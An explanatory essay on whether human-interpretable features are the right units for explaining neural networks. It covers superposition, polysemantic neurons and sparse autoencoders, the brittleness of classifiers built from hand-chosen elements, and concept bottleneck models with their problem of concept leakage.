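# Whether human-interpretable features are the right units for explaining neural networks

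## What would make something the right unit for explaining a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose its general layout, and a training process then adjusts millions or billions of internal constants, called weights, until the outputs suit the task. The finished network may label photographs or write fluent prose while its makers have little idea how it does either. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then check the hypothesis.

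A neural network has obvious components, but it is far from clear that any of them makes sense when studied alone. Much recent research has therefore worked with pieces called features, which people can give names such as "Arabic text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers disagree about whether these are the right pieces, and following the disagreement requires a little of the arithmetic.

### Activations, neurons and directions

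A network works in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) gives the standard formula for a layer as a = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list of numbers, W holds the layer's weights, b holds constants called biases, and σ is a simple function applied separately to each number in Wx + b. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The output a is the layer's activation. Each number in it is the output of one neuron, and researchers treat the whole list as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

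For example, suppose a layer of three neurons receives the numbers 2 and 1 as input. The first neuron has weights 1 and 0 and no bias, so it outputs 2. The second has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 1, so it outputs 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The third has weights −1 and 1 and no bias, so its sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer's activation is (2, 2, 0).

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or, geometrically, a line in the space of activations. The direction (1, 1, 0) weights the first two neurons equally and leaves out the third, and the activation in the example lies exactly along it. A single neuron is also a direction, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first neuron. Three neurons therefore give three single-neuron directions and infinitely many that combine neurons.

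*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that the architecture sometimes gives us a reason to prefer neurons to mixtures of them. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. Other parts of a network give no such reason. For example, language models have a "residual stream", a running total to which each layer adds its results. One could scramble all its coordinates with a reversible transformation and undo the scrambling in the weights that come next, and the network would still compute exactly the same thing. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out.

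### Three meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for at least three things: a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat in a photograph; a direction in activation space; and a variable that earlier layers compute and later layers depend on. Some authors use different terms for these meanings. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the pattern in the input a "feature", the direction a "feature vector", and the direction's strength on a given input a "feature activation". *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) uses the word in the third sense. Its features form a circuit in which each feature depends on a few from the previous layer. For example, one layer might check whether both inputs in certain pairs are present, and the next might check whether any pair passed.

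Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad, since "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The second, a property that people understand, would exclude a chemical pattern that no chemist has noticed, even though a network that predicts protein structures might rely on it. They settled provisionally on the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

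The loose usage can do harm because the three meanings don't always pick out the same things, as an example in Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* shows. Suppose a layer represents four kinds of picture: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers depend on colour and shape separately. "Blue square" is a property of the input, and it is also a direction, because activations for blue squares point a particular way. A method that tries to describe each activation with as few patterns as possible may well choose the four compounds, since each picture can then be described with one pattern instead of two, a colour and a shape. Yet no later step depends on blue squares as such, so reporting the four compounds would misdescribe the computation even though it describes the activations correctly. Apollo Research calls the compounds features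 of the activations, as opposed to features of the model.

Conversely, a network might depend heavily on a quantity that people can't easily interpret. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a counter that records how often some internal procedure has repeated. The counter would match nothing in the input, and only a person who already understood the procedure would know what it meant.

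### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Neurons were the natural first candidates, and some of them are easy to understand. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that detect curves, but it also has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons polysemantic when they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

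Cats and cars may only seem unrelated, since they might share some quality that the neuron detects, such as sleekness. An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, describes a test. If the neuron detected sleekness, images generated to excite it strongly should include snakes and ferrets. Researchers who ran experiments like this got cats and cars instead.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active too. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that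 any one input contains few of them.

Suppose a layer of three neurons stores four properties as the directions (1, 1, 0) for cat, (0, 1, 1) for car, (1, 0, 1) for snow and (1, 1, 1) for night. The second neuron is active for cats, cars and night, so it is hard to interpret on its own. But a neuron in the next layer with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1 outputs 1 for a cat and, after ReLU, 0 for each of the others. The scheme fails when too many properties are present at once. A picture with a cat, a car and snow, each at half strength, gives (1, 1, 1), which is also the code for night, and no later layer could tell the two apart. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states the general case as y = Φx, where x is a long list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and y is the much shorter activation. Recovering x from y would be impossible if x could be anything, but it is often possible when x is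 sparse.

To see whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. This shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

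A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Their model has a single on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts the right word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two situations, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated situations, even without superposition.

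Still, superposition gave researchers a strong reason to look elsewhere. If it is correct, the meaningful units are overlapping directions that outnumber the neurons. Older techniques for simplifying data cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, so many groups turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two further reasons for the move: networks seemed to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, and they seemed to spread facts over many neurons.

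### Brittleness, and five tests of a unit

A system is brittle if it works on the expected cases but fails sharply on slightly different ones. Ordinary testing can miss this because developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test contains no new kinds of examples. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, that pattern would have disappeared and the model would have endangered the patients it rated as safe. Lipton also describes image classifiers that score well on ordinary tests but mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to see.

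Explanations can fail on inputs the researcher hasn't checked. For example, a researcher might look at fifty news articles and label a direction "Arabic text" when it actually responds to the Arabic alphabet. The direction would then also respond to Persian, which is written in a version of that alphabet. A good unit has to offer more than a plausible label, and the literature contains at least five separate requirements.

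1. People can describe it. Lipton calls this decomposability: each part of a model has an intuitive explanation, as a branch of a decision tree does when it asks whether a patient's blood pressure exceeds some figure.

2. The description predicts new cases. Bricken and colleagues want an account of when a feature is active that makes sense on varied data, including artificial examples designed to catch it out. A label that merely summarises the examples from which someone wrote it fails here.

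3. The same units are found again. If a second run of the method, or a run on different text, returns a different set, it becomes hard to believe that either set belongs to the network. Sharkey and colleagues note that the units sparse autoencoders find do depend on the data used to train them, and call this undesirable in a method that researchers had hoped would reveal the fundamental units of computation.

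4. The network uses it. Changing the unit's strength should change the later layers and the output in a way that fits the description. This is trickier to establish than it looks. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates that altering a part of the activation can change behaviour exactly as expected by waking a dormant pathway, one that plays no part when the network runs undisturbed.

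5. Together the units leave little out. One way to measure this is to replace the true activation with the version rebuilt from the units and see how much worse the network performs. Whatever the units fail to rebuild is the reconstruction error.

A unit can easily meet some of these demands and fail others. A dictionary with a separate entry for every example in the data would leave nothing out, but Smith credits the researcher Leo Gao with the observation that this limit is uninteresting, because the entries would predict nothing about the next example. The network in Smith's thought experiment uses a counter that hardly anyone could describe by looking at inputs. Apollo Research points out that if two quantities in the training data always move together, the relationship will show up in the activations even if the network makes no use of it. People could describe the relationship, the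 description would hold on fresh data from the same source, and repeated runs would probably find it each time. But altering it in the activations would not change what the network does, because no computation depends on it.

How much a failure matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants an alarm for one kind of dangerous behaviour can use a very incomplete list of units, provided the unit behind the alarm remains reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who hopes to check every feature and certify that none is dangerous needs a nearly complete list. Smith finds this second strategy in the literature but doubts it.

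The dispute is over how many of these tests named features pass, and whether that is enough. Few people deny that networks represent some concepts as directions, and even Smith, a critic, thinks the evidence for this is considerable. He rejects the strong feature hypothesis, the claim that everything a network computes can be described using directions that each stand for one understandable concept. Those who favour learned features can reply that the features need not be complete to be useful, and that they were learned from the network's own activations rather than chosen by a designer. Some critics doubt that this difference is enough, since earlier classifiers built from nameable parts were brittle. Others accept the search for readable units but think researchers were wrong to abandon neurons. In October 2026, for example, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers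 had misread the classic evidence for superposition. By the end of November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) had contested Cammarata's conclusion with measurements on 23 models.

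## What happened when people chose a classifier's elements by hand?

For most of the period between the 1950s and 2012, people who built a classifier began by deciding what it should look for, such as vertical strokes and loops for reading letters, or edges at particular angles for detecting cars. Parts like these, which people choose and define before they build the classifier, are called named elements. Training, if there was any, mostly adjusted how much each element counted. The approach suited slow computers and small collections of examples, and designers knew what every part was for. But the classifiers tended to fail on inputs their designers hadn't planned for. They failed for several reasons, only some of which have much to do with people choosing or naming the elements.

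### Detectors for letters

In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a model for recognition problems that nobody could fully specify in advance. His example was a machine that types from speech, which many people had tried and failed to build. The model consists of simple detectors that Selfridge called demons. According to the psychology textbook *Sensation & Perception* (Oxford University Press), "feature demons" work in parallel, each checking the input for one feature, such as a vertical line. Their outputs go to "cognitive demons", one for each letter, and a "decision demon" picks the letter whose cognitive demon responds most strongly.

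The psychologist C. George Boeree illustrates this with the letter R, which has a vertical line, a "belly" at the upper right and a "leg" at the lower right. Suppose each letter's score is the number of its features present minus the number missing. A clean R then scores 3 for R and 2 for P, which needs only the line and the belly, so the program reads it correctly. If the pen skips and the leg detector finds nothing, the score for R falls to 2 − 1 = 1 while the score for P stays at 2, so the program reads the letter as a P.

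Selfridge liked the arrangement partly because he thought it "easier to modify an assembly of quasi-independent modules" than a machine whose parts all interact. A person can study or replace the leg detector and leave the rest alone. He claimed only that the model seemed, on paper, less inflexible than many earlier proposals.

Two years later, Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler let the computer choose the detectors too. They reported their program in *A Pattern-Recognition Program that Generates, Evaluates, and Adjusts its Own Operators* (*Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference*, 1961) and described a faster revision in a later printing. They complained that hand-built readers often missed whole classes of patterns that looked to a person only trivially different from the expected ones.

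Their program received each letter as a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with 1 for ink and 0 for no ink. Its detectors, which they called operators, were 5 by 5 squares in which each cell held a 1, a 0 or a blank that matched either. The program slid each operator across the letter and found every position where all the 1s and 0s matched. It then recorded the number of matches, their average horizontal and vertical positions, and their average squared distance from the centre. For every letter it had already processed, the program stored a list of these numbers with a weight for each. It identified a new letter by finding the stored list that differed least from the new letter's numbers. When it confused two letters, or nearly did, it raised the weight of any number that would have distinguished them correctly by itself and lowered the weight of any that favoured the wrong letter.

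A programmer could supply the operators, or the program could make them. To make one, it copied a random patch of the letter it was reading, blanked the 0s next to any 1s, and then blanked other cells at random so that the operator would tolerate small distortions. It replaced operators whose weights stayed low with new ones. It could also combine two earlier measurements with a randomly chosen logical or arithmetic operation and keep the result as a new measurement.

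Uhr and Vossler ran the program on seven sets of the hand-printed letters A to E, and got these results:

| What the program worked from | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| 48 operators designed by people, for lines, curves, stroke ends and so on | about 70–80%, on the last three or four sets |
| The 400 single cells of the grid, plus 500 combinations | a little over 30% |
| Up to 40 operators of its own, plus 160 combinations | 86%, on sets two to seven |
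| The same, on a second pass through the same letters | 94% |

The program's own operators scored higher, but the comparison is imperfect. Uhr and Vossler changed the learning rules between runs, and some of those changes seemed to help by themselves. The samples were also tiny, since 86% of six sets is about 26 letters out of 30. In one respect the comparison favoured the hand-designed operators, because their score covers only the later sets, when the program had had the most practice. The machine's choices seem to have been at least as good as the programmers'. Uhr and Vossler thought the program had made an "apparently, more powerful" choice than the one that research on human vision had suggested to them.

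The poor result for single cells suggests that human choices still mattered. With only a few dozen examples, a program that started from raw cells did much worse than one that started from lines and curves. Even in the successful version, where people no longer chose the individual elements, they still decided what kind of elements were possible by setting the size of the operators and choosing the four numbers to record.

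Machine-made operators did not guarantee good results on unfamiliar inputs either. After three passes through three sets of ten letters, the original program identified 97% of them correctly, but only 70% of a new fourth set. Uhr and Vossler did better with the revised program, which identified 96% of new examples of the full alphabet after six passes. But on cartoon faces and simple objects, it scored 95% on familiar drawings and 70% on new ones. On Arabic handwriting, the corresponding scores were 60% and 55%.

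### Rules taken from experts

By the 1980s, many AI researchers were building elements out of what specialists told them. A National Bureau of Standards report (1982) quotes Edward Feigenbaum, who defines an expert system as a program that uses knowledge and "inference procedures" on problems that would otherwise require significant human expertise. In *Much coming from little*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1999) writes that builders obtained the knowledge by asking an expert enough questions. Michie (1985) describes the usual layout, in which one part holds rules that link situations to actions and another, the database, holds an up-to-date account of the problem.

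PLANTING, a system from the US Department of Agriculture, is a good example because its subject is ordinary. According to exhibit text from the mid-1980s at the Computer History Museum, it advised farmers on which machinery to buy and how to avoid soil erosion. The farmer entered the soil and planting conditions, and the program compared them with its rules and listed suitable machines. It also gave a warning if the erosion hazard exceeded the tolerance for the area. One rule for choosing a machine first requires that the soil and crop residue be cut with a "bubble coulter" or a "narrow fluted coulter", which are two kinds of cutting disc. The rule applies only if its other conditions also hold.

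Such a program is about as readable as a classifier can be, because anyone who knows farm machinery can trace a recommendation back to the rules behind it. But if a manufacturer brings out a new disc that cuts much as a bubble coulter does, the rule for bubble coulters will not apply, because no rule mentions the new disc. The program has no way to match the two by similarity, whereas a human adviser could probably do so by looking at the disc.

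John Holland, a computer scientist who worked on adaptive systems, made this kind of failure a central complaint. In the 1986 book *Induction*, quoted in Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, he and his co-authors call "brittleness" characteristic of most expert systems. Their alternative, the learning classifier system, also uses rules but has general mechanisms for generating new ones and testing whether existing ones are effective. Rules that contribute to success gain strength, and the system recombines strong rules to form new candidates.

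Holland kept explicit rules, which he would have had to give up if they had been the source of brittleness. He blamed, in effect, the lack of any way for the system to revise its rules when circumstances changed. But his rules were less readable than PLANTING's. Their conditions were typically strings of 1s, 0s and "don't care" symbols, rather like Uhr and Vossler's operators, and nobody needed a word for what such a string matched.

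Expert systems can also reasonably be defended on the grounds that nobody meant them to be general. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observe that these programs often succeeded because of their narrow focus. A farmer with common crops and common machines might use PLANTING for years without meeting a case its developers had overlooked. Problems arise when someone relies on such a program near the limits of what it covers, particularly if its output doesn't show where those limits are.

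### Edges and parts

There were too many possible images for anyone to write rules for recognizing whole objects, so designers wrote a fixed procedure for turning pixels into more useful numbers and trained a learning algorithm on those numbers. The best-known procedure for detecting objects was the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find people in photographs.

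HOG starts by measuring how quickly the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction. It divides the picture into small cells, usually 8 by 8 pixels, sorts the edges in each cell into nine ranges of angle, and adds up the edge strengths in each range. It then divides these totals by the overall edge strength in the surrounding cells. If the pixels on either side of a point have brightness 60 and 100, the difference is 40. In half the light they would be 30 and 50, a difference of 20, but every other edge nearby would halve as well, so the numbers after division would stay the same. A standard window for detecting a person yields 3,780 numbers, and a simple classifier multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results.

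A rigid template matches poorly when an object bends or the camera angle changes slightly. Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues therefore built the deformable parts model, which has one coarse HOG template for the whole object and several finer ones for its parts. Each part has a usual position, and the model subtracts a penalty when the part moves away from it. If a part scores 3 in its usual position but 5 a little to the left, and the penalty for moving there is 1, the model uses the second position and adds 4 to the object's total score. The designers chose the number of parts and the method for computing HOG features, while training determined what each part would match, without labels such as "wheel" or "arm".

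These detectors made some baffling mistakes, such as reporting a car in a picture of a lake. Researchers disagreed about whether to blame the features, the training examples or the learning algorithm. To investigate, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, turned HOG numbers back into pictures so that people could see what HOG had kept of an image. The study became known as *HOGgles*, the title of its 2013 conference version.

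HOG can't be inverted exactly because many different images give the same HOG numbers. Vondrick and colleagues approximated the inverse by learning two paired dictionaries of about a thousand entries each, one of image patches and one of the matching HOG patterns. An image patch is x = Uα and its HOG description is y = Vα, where U and V are the two dictionaries and α is a list of strengths, mostly zeros, that both share. To invert a new description y, the program finds a sparse α for which Vα is close to y, then displays Uα. If 0.7 of HOG pattern 12 plus 0.3 of HOG pattern 40 rebuilds the description, the picture is 0.7 of image patch 12 plus 0.3 of image patch 40.

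When they did this for confident false alarms, the results looked like the objects the detector had reported, and the lake contained something very like a car. It is hard to see from the original photographs why a chair detector would respond to a bus, or a person detector to cherries, but both mistakes look reasonable after the conversion. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that "the features are to blame", and that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not remove these errors.

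The dictionary came from natural photographs, so it might make ambiguous edges more recognisable than they should be, given the HOG numbers. A further experiment partly addresses this concern. The researchers showed people HOG pictures of about 5,000 windows for each of several categories. The parts model had scored all these windows highly, but only about a fifth contained the right object. Twenty-five people judged each window, and their average vote became its score. People ranked the windows about as well as the parts model did for cars, slightly better for chairs and slightly worse for people, with the most room for improvement on cats. They were almost perfect when they judged chairs in the original photographs.

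So the photographs contained a great deal of information about chairs that the HOG pictures lacked. The inversion may have lost some of it, and people may not be the ideal learners the study assumes, since they have little practice with such pictures. The result for cats also suggests that the learning algorithm failed to use some of the available information. The later write-up, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), is worded more carefully. It acknowledges that detectors make many kinds of error and attributes "these particular failures" to HOG. That weaker claim seems well supported.

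The study also suggests that hand-designed features were hard to understand together, even for experts who knew what each one measured. Each HOG number has an exact definition, and researchers normally displayed a set of several thousand as a diagram of small oriented strokes. Vondrick and colleagues showed people these diagrams and asked which of twenty categories each came from. Ordinary participants were right 19% of the time, and doctoral students in computer vision 23%. With the dictionary pictures, ordinary participants reached 38%.

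### The ImageNet result of 2012

In the annual ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up combined several hand-designed descriptions of each image, including relatives of HOG, and had an error rate of 26.2%.

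AlexNet started from pixels and learned all its intermediate steps. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calls the result an earthquake because it showed how much accuracy people could gain by using many layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be interpretable. Bau adds that readable methods such as decision trees had already begun to fall behind in the late 1990s, as the amount of data grew. Rich Sutton later made this pattern famous as the "Bitter Lesson".

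Most of the eleven-point gap was due to hand-designed features, since both teams had the same labelled photographs available. Krizhevsky's team reached 15.3% by averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection. The five that used only the competition's photographs had an error rate of 16.4%, so the extra data explains about one point. Computing power mattered much more than the extra data. The method for training such networks had been well known since 1986, but a network with 60 million weights needed more labelled images than anyone had in the 1980s, and training it took two graphics processors most of a week.

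Many of the detectors in AlexNet's first layer responded to edges at particular angles, much as HOG does, so AlexNet did not show that the hand-chosen elements were wrong. Others responded to patches of colour, which HOG mostly discards, and the later layers could build on all of them in ways that no designer had specified.

### Why the hand-built classifiers failed

Missing elements are the cause with the clearest evidence. In the chair experiment, people did far better with photographs than with HOG's output, and no algorithm given only that output can recover what HOG discarded, however much data it trains on. People caused this problem by fixing the list of elements before training. Names had little to do with it, since nobody had everyday words for most of the 3,780 numbers, and an unnamed recipe that discarded the same information would have failed in the same way.

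An element on the list can also have an unreliable detector, like the leg of the R when the pen skips. Uhr and Vossler's operators responded only if every specified cell matched, so a slanted or broken stroke could easily keep one from responding. This unreliability had more to do with limited data and computing power than with naming the elements. Their computer took 25 seconds to process one letter when it had five to choose from, and they did not test the original program on the whole alphabet because it would have taken too long. With those limits, nobody could tune a detector on thousands of people's handwriting. Researchers later trained detectors for named attributes such as stripes on many labelled photographs, which at least made this part of the problem feasible to solve.

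A decision that depends on many detectors can be unreliable even when each detector is fairly reliable, because their errors compound. Suppose a rule like PLANTING's had ten conditions, and the program judged each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would judge all ten correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To get all ten right 95% of the time, it would have to judge each one correctly about 99.5% of the time.

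Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten judgements always failed together, say because the farmer had described the wrong field, they would all be right 95% of the time. If no two ever failed on the same case, the figure would be 50%. The way the classifier combines its elements matters at least as much. Under the original assumptions, a classifier that needs only eight of the ten judgements to be right would succeed in almost 99% of cases. Pandemonium, Uhr and Vossler's program and the parts model all added up evidence in roughly this way, so one missing feature did not necessarily rule out the right answer. Errors therefore compound mainly in long chains of yes-or-no decisions. Named elements encourage people to write such chains, because people naturally state rules as "if it has this and this and this", but errors in unnamed elements would compound just as badly in the same chain.

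A different problem probably produced the false car in the lake. The same element can indicate different things in different contexts. HOG may have captured the edges in that picture quite accurately, but edges that usually come from a car on a street come from something else on a lake. Vondrick and colleagues found a similar effect in a photograph of a man standing in a dark room. Because HOG compensates for poor light, it brought out a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him that people could not see in the photograph. This compensation helps when a car is in shadow, but it can also bring out clutter that the shadow would have hidden. Human choice was mostly to blame here, because the designers gave each element one definition for every setting, and training could change its weight but not its definition. More computing power helped only once it allowed networks to learn elements that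 depend on their surroundings.

Finally, a hand-chosen list of elements has to be maintained. Uhr and Vossler granted that programmers could probably extend the best hand-built letter readers to new patterns, but thought each extension would be "an ad hoc complication where it should be a simplification". Expert systems took even more work to extend, since a new machine or a new crop meant interviewing the expert again and checking that the new rules were consistent with the old ones. Faster computers do little to reduce this work, because it comes from having people choose the elements. Uhr and Vossler's program and Holland's rule systems avoided much of it by generating and discarding their own elements, but their designers gave up knowing in advance what those elements would mean.

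## Did it help to learn detectors for named concepts from examples?

Hand-built classifiers had failed for several reasons, and unreliable detectors looked like the easiest to fix. By the late 2000s, researchers had large collections of photographs and good learning algorithms. People could still choose the concepts, such as "has stripes" or "lives in water", while a computer learned to detect each one from labelled examples. Some classifiers built from named concepts eventually performed as well as ordinary networks. But the detectors remained unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, and training created a new problem, because a concept's score could carry information unrelated to its name.

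### Recognising animals from a description

An ordinary classifier can't recognise leopards if its training pictures include none. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, proposed describing the new animal in words. A computer that had learned to detect spots, claws and hooves from pictures of other animals could then recognise leopards once a person specified which of these features they have.

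The dataset's web page, ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), describes 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. Lampert and his colleagues matched the animals to a table that psychologists had compiled in 1991, which gives each animal a value for each of 85 attributes, such as colours, body parts and habitat. They trained on 40 of the animals and tested on the other ten.

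Their better method, direct attribute prediction, first gives every training photograph its animal's row from the table. It then trains a separate detector for each attribute, which outputs the probability that the attribute is present. For a new photograph x, it gives each candidate animal c the score

score(c) = ∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ)

Here aₘᶜ is the table's value of attribute m for animal c. The numerator is the detector's probability for that value, and the denominator is how common the value is among the training animals, so a match on a rare value counts for more. The program picks the animal with the highest score.

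Suppose the only two attributes are having spots, which is true of 20% of the training animals, and living in water, which is true of 30%. For one photograph, the detectors output 0.8 for spots and 0.1 for water. A leopard has spots and doesn't live in water, so it scores (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.7), or about 5.1. A pig has neither attribute, so it scores (0.2/0.8) × (0.9/0.7), or about 0.3. In poor light, the spots detector might output only 0.1. The leopard's score would then drop to about 0.6 and the pig's would rise to about 1.4, so the program would label the photograph "pig".

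Gao's lecture slides on the work (2016) report that the method was 40.5% accurate on the ten new animals, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary classifier trained on pictures of those ten animals was 65.9% accurate. A second method, which first worked out which familiar animals a photograph resembled and then inferred the attributes from them, was 27.8% accurate.

An accuracy of 40.5% is respectable for animals the program had no pictures of, but the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the possible answers were limited to the ten new animals. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) replaced the original hand-designed image features with the output of a deep network, which raised accuracy to 57.1%. However, six of the ten test animals were among the categories on which that network had been trained. With ten test animals that avoided this overlap,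 accuracy was 44.1%. When they then allowed any of the 50 animals as an answer, the method identified 88.7% of the familiar animals and 0.0% of the new ones.

Another method in the comparison used the same attributes and identified 16.8% of the new animals, so the vocabulary wasn't solely responsible for that zero. This method learned how well a whole photograph matched a whole row of the table, without separate detectors.

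### Why the attribute detectors were unreliable

Attributes can be harder to learn than the objects that have them. Jayaraman and Grauman (2014) give two reasons in *Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes*. Some attributes nearly always occur together, so a detector trained only on pictures of furry brown bears can't tell "furry" from "brown". One word can also cover very different appearances, such as a bumpy road and a bumpy rash. Labelling whole classes at once adds more errors, because every photograph of a person gets the label "has hands" even if no hands are visible.

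Jayaraman and Grauman built decision trees that took the detectors' errors into account, instead of trying to improve the detectors. A decision tree sorts things using a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers measured how often each detector was wrong on held-out photographs and used these error rates to train the trees. If the detector for "gray" responded to only 60% of gray things, the training procedure gave an elephant a weight of 0.6 on the "yes" branch and 0.4 on the "no" branch. The finished trees therefore relied more on questions for which the detectors were reliable.

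Allowing for detector errors raised accuracy on the animals from 40.5% to 43.0%. The gain was much larger on a set of ten kinds of scene, such as mineshafts and shoe shops. Trees that treated every detector's answer as correct got 13.2% right, barely better than guessing, while trees that used the same detectors but allowed for errors got 56.2%. This is good evidence that errors compound in chains of yes-or-no decisions, and that allowing for them when combining the detectors' answers can recover much of the lost accuracy.

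When Jayaraman and Grauman built the trees with the detectors' true error rates on the ten new animals, which nobody would know in practice, accuracy rose to 54.2%. So the detectors made different errors on new animals than on familiar ones, and measurements on familiar animals couldn't fully correct for this. Jayaraman and Grauman also tried attributes that an algorithm had discovered because they were easy to detect and good at separating classes. With these, accuracy was 48.7%, compared with 43.0% for the named attributes. But discovered attributes may not match any word, and without words a person can't define a new animal by describing it.

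### Concept bottleneck models

By 2020 deep networks could learn much better detectors, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues used them to revive the two-stage design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In their model, ŷ = f(g(x)), g turns an input x into one score for each named concept, and f predicts the answer ŷ from those scores alone. They tested it on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also tested it on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

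Each training example has an input x, true concept values c and a true answer y. Let L_C be the penalty for wrong concepts and L_Y the penalty for a wrong answer. Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent training chooses g to minimise the sum of L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(c), y), so f learns from true concept values.
- Sequential training finds g in the same way and then chooses f to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so f learns from predicted values.
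- Joint training chooses both together to minimise the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

They compared these with a standard network with no concept penalty. The x-ray errors below are typical distances (root mean square) from the radiologists' grade, which runs from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified on unfamiliar backgrounds |
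|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

Using named concepts did not make predictions on the x-rays worse, and the sequential model matched the standard one with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, named concepts lowered accuracy by a few percentage points. The last column shows a test of brittleness. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as sky for every robin, then shuffled the backgrounds before testing the models. The standard network had relied on the backgrounds more than the concept models had. A concept such as "black wings" belongs to many species, so it had appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the backgrounds were less useful for detecting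 it. Even the best models got nearly half the birds wrong in this test, which Koh and colleagues call a toy experiment. They don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

A bottleneck also lets a person correct the model while it is in use. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score and f will produce a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification improved too, but usually only after several corrections, and Koh and colleagues describe those results as optimistic. They had given all birds of a species the same concept values by majority vote, and they assumed the person making corrections never made a mistake.

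Replacing the predicted concept scores with the true values made one x-ray model's grades slightly less accurate. That model was trained jointly with λ set to 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, and its concept scores had evidently come to mean something other than what their names suggested.

### How a concept score can carry other information

Researchers call this problem leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a model to decide whether the remaining digits were odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both concepts was always "no", so a classifier that used only the concepts should have been right half the time, but the trained model was right 69% of the time.

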